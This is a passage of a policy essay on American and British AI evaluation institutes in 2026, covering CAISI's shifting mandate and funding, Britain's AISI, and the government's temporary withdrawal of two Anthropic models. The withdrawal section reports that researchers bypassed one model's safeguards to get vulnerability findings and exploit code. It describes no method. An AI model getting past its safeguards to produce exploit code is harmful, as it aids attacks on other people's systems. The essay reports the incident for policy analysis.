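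There is a reasonable case for giving the NSA this role, since it knows far more about cyberattacks than a standards agency does. Senator Budd's office accepted that in its June letter, but wanted CAISI to keep working alongside the NSA, partly because CAISI's research helps evaluators outside government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raised more practical doubts about the order, which relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear which organisations should do the technical work. The voluntary framework could also miss dangerous models if a major developer declined to take part or 30 days was too short to find the problem.

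### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Ten days after the order, the government showed that it could also use force. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and given Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

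On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing new. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. The company still trained a new filter, which it said blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too dangerous for general release. If the safeguards were easy to get around, the government had good reason to worry about Fable too.

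An independent evaluator could have done a lot to settle this by testing the technique on Fable and older models and publishing the comparison. Instead the public had only Anthropic's own comparison. CAISI had apparently tested the model days before the withdrawal, but its results had little influence on the decision, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* in Transformer, a news site funded mainly by Coefficient Giving. Anthropic later wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Officials had told CAISI to stop publishing, so the public learned its opinion from Anthropic.

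The government relented in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was back the next day. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for the government's research. In Adan and colleagues' terms, supplying that computing power gives a developer some infrastructure authority over the government's own tests. Anthropic did not mention independent evaluators in any of these promises.

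OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also notes this restriction. OpenAI got approval for a broad release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

The order expressly rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing, but critics on both left and right think the government now has a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion in June. The critics are probably right about the pressure on developers, because after the Fable episode companies know that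 refusing even a polite request from Washington could have consequences.

This strengthens one premise of the case for government backing, that a state can compel a developer when a nonprofit cannot. It also shows that evaluators do not automatically benefit from that power. The government used it to stop a release and to get access for its own staff, and there is no public evidence that any evaluator got to test a model as a result.

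### CAISI's position by late 2026

CAISI's staff kept testing through all this, but in April 2026 the White House removed its new leader, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer reported that the decision was partly due to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. By November CAISI had no permanent leader, according to ABC News. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

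CAISI is also short of money. Transformer puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million. Congress provided $10 million of that, and the rest is half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. CAISI will lose a third of its budget when the loan runs out if nothing replaces it. METR's recent funding commitments are nearly five times CAISI's annual funding.

### The British record

Britain's institute was the first to go through a change of government. Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, eight months after the Conservatives founded the institute, and kept both it and its programmes. That autumn the institute opened the Systemic AI Safety grants and the bounty for new tests.

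When British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, they said it would no longer focus on bias or on AI's role in spreading disinformation, according to Fortune. It kept its work on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, loss of control and societal resilience. Its publications suggest that it cut back mainly on bias and continued some work related to disinformation. In September 2025 it published a large study of whether chatbots inform or misinform voters, and that December *Science* published its research on AI persuasion.

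AISI also continued to fund outsiders. It named 20 winners of the systemic safety grants in April 2025, after the renaming. In February 2026 the Alignment Project, a research fund that AISI runs with partners, announced its first 60 projects and total funding of £27 million. AISI has also made new agreements with companies and with the German and Australian governments.

AISI's 2024 agreement with its American counterpart, CAISI, has outlasted a change of government and a renaming of the institute in both countries. The two institutes jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and AISI published the results while CAISI's own reports were on hold. An institute's work can therefore reach the public through a foreign partner, at least when the subject is a Chinese model.

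| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| New governing party | January 2025 | July 2024 |
| Annual funding | About $15 million, a third of it borrowed | £66 million (about $86 million) |
| Leadership | No permanent leader in November 2026 | A former GCHQ official took over in September 2025 |
| Publishing | Paused since June 2026 | Continuing |
| Place in government | NSA leads on covered models | Works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its technology chief advises the prime minister |
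| Founding statute | None | None |

AISI has been a steadier partner than CAISI. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Fable and Mythos credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. But AISI's political circumstances have been easier. Labour broadly agreed with the Conservatives about AISI, while Trump came to office promising to repeal Biden's AI policy. AISI has no more legal protection than CAISI, and nobody yet knows how it would fare under a prime minister who disliked it.

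### What evaluators lost

The harm to CAISI has done little financial harm to evaluators, because CAISI's budget is too small for it to have become a major customer. SecureBio does have a CAISI contract, but it works on biological threats, one of the priorities named in the new mandate. No evaluator has publicly reported losing a contract because of either renaming, though evaluators rarely announce such losses.

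The evaluators also lost little access, because METR, Apollo and Transluce deal directly with developers. The export controls may have interrupted that access. An evaluator that began testing Fable on the day of its release would have had it for three days, then lost it for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's announcement mentions no exemption for testers. If the government had kept the ban on foreign nationals and Anthropic had found a way to check nationality, evaluators with foreign staff would have had a lasting access problem, and so would AISI.

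The clearest loss for evaluators is influence. In 2025 METR proposed that CAISI's predecessor review developers' risk plans and safety cases. Even if CAISI did so now, it would have little say over releases and might not be able to publish its conclusions. Evaluators that study loss of control have lost more influence than those that study biology or hacking, because security agencies already care about those two areas. METR and Apollo have found other audiences in Congress, the EU and the developers.

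Evaluators that study everyday harms have the strongest reason to complain. Britain dropped bias as a focus within months of America's turn towards national security, so both countries' institutes became less promising customers for these evaluators. Humane Intelligence, one such evaluator, lacks a secure income, but there is no public evidence that the change in priorities is the cause.

Philanthropy explains much of the difference. By the earlier starting estimate, METR gets about $950,000 a year from governments. If all of it stopped and nothing else changed, its net assets at the end of 2024 would have covered the gap for more than five years. An evaluator that spends £2 million a year, gets 60% of it from one ministry and has six months of spending in reserve would have less time. If the ministry withdrew its funding, the £1 million reserve would cover the missing £1.2 million a year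 for ten months, and the evaluator would probably start dismissing staff well before then.

Donors can change their minds too, and they answer only to themselves. But a dozen foundations and individuals are unlikely to all change course at once, as a government can after an election.

### The right to change course

Elected governments are entitled to set new priorities, and evaluators have no right to a public contract. An institute that kept pursuing the last government's agenda after voters had rejected it would be unaccountable. Biden had set his AI policy by executive order, so Trump could fairly replace it the same way. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

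This is a good defence of the renamings, because a government that thinks hacking matters more than bias should spend its testing budget on hacking. It is a weaker defence of the pause on CAISI's reports, because voters need some of the information in them to judge whether the new priorities are wise. It also does not justify abrupt decisions, since a ministry can change its agenda and still honour existing contracts, give suppliers several months' notice and publish the work it has already paid for.

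Evaluators can prepare for ordinary policy changes by limiting any one government to, say, a fifth of their income and by asking for the right to publish unfinished work if the customer cancels it. They can do much less about an official who wants to suppress a particular result, though a law might help with that.

### Protecting an institute by law

The most immediate American proposal is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in June 2026. A text from the House Science Committee (2026), apparently a draft of the same bill, would require the commerce secretary to set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation at NIST within 60 days. Transformer reports that the bill would write CAISI's current duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. House members had wanted more, but a procedural rule stopped them from exceeding that amount.

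A founding statute would make CAISI harder to abolish and might help it recruit, since scientists could expect to keep their jobs after the next election. It would not by itself have prevented most of what happened in 2026, because the White House could still have removed the director, given the covered models to the NSA and ordered a pause in publication. To protect evaluators, the law would also need to require CAISI to publish its results by a deadline, with exceptions for dangerous details, and let its outside partners publish if CAISI missed the deadline.

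Larger changes are further off. The Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million for CAISI and move it out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. According to Transformer, a dispute over how far the draft should override state laws left the bill almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Some House members have also discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, State or War, partly because the Commerce Department's job of promoting growth can conflict with safety. The Energy Department has supercomputers and national security expertise. A move to the War Department would bring CAISI closer to classified knowledge, but independent evaluators would probably see even less of its work.

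The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but only with public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The disclosure would let evaluators check the government's reasons against their own tests.

Funding also needs protection, because Congress can authorise $100 million for an agency and then appropriate a tenth of it. Multi-year funding would help CAISI's partners as well as its staff. An evaluator with a three-year grant that depends on a new appropriation every year can count on only one year of salaries. If CAISI set aside the full amount at the start, the evaluator could hire for all three years, and the next administration would find it harder to use the money as leverage. That administration would also have less freedom to spend on its own priorities, so such grants should probably cover only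 part of the budget.

The politics may become slightly easier in January 2027, when Democrats take the majority. Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, was already pressing the incoming Congress to act. Any bill would still need the signature of a president who opposed federal AI legislation as recently as September, or enough votes to override his veto.
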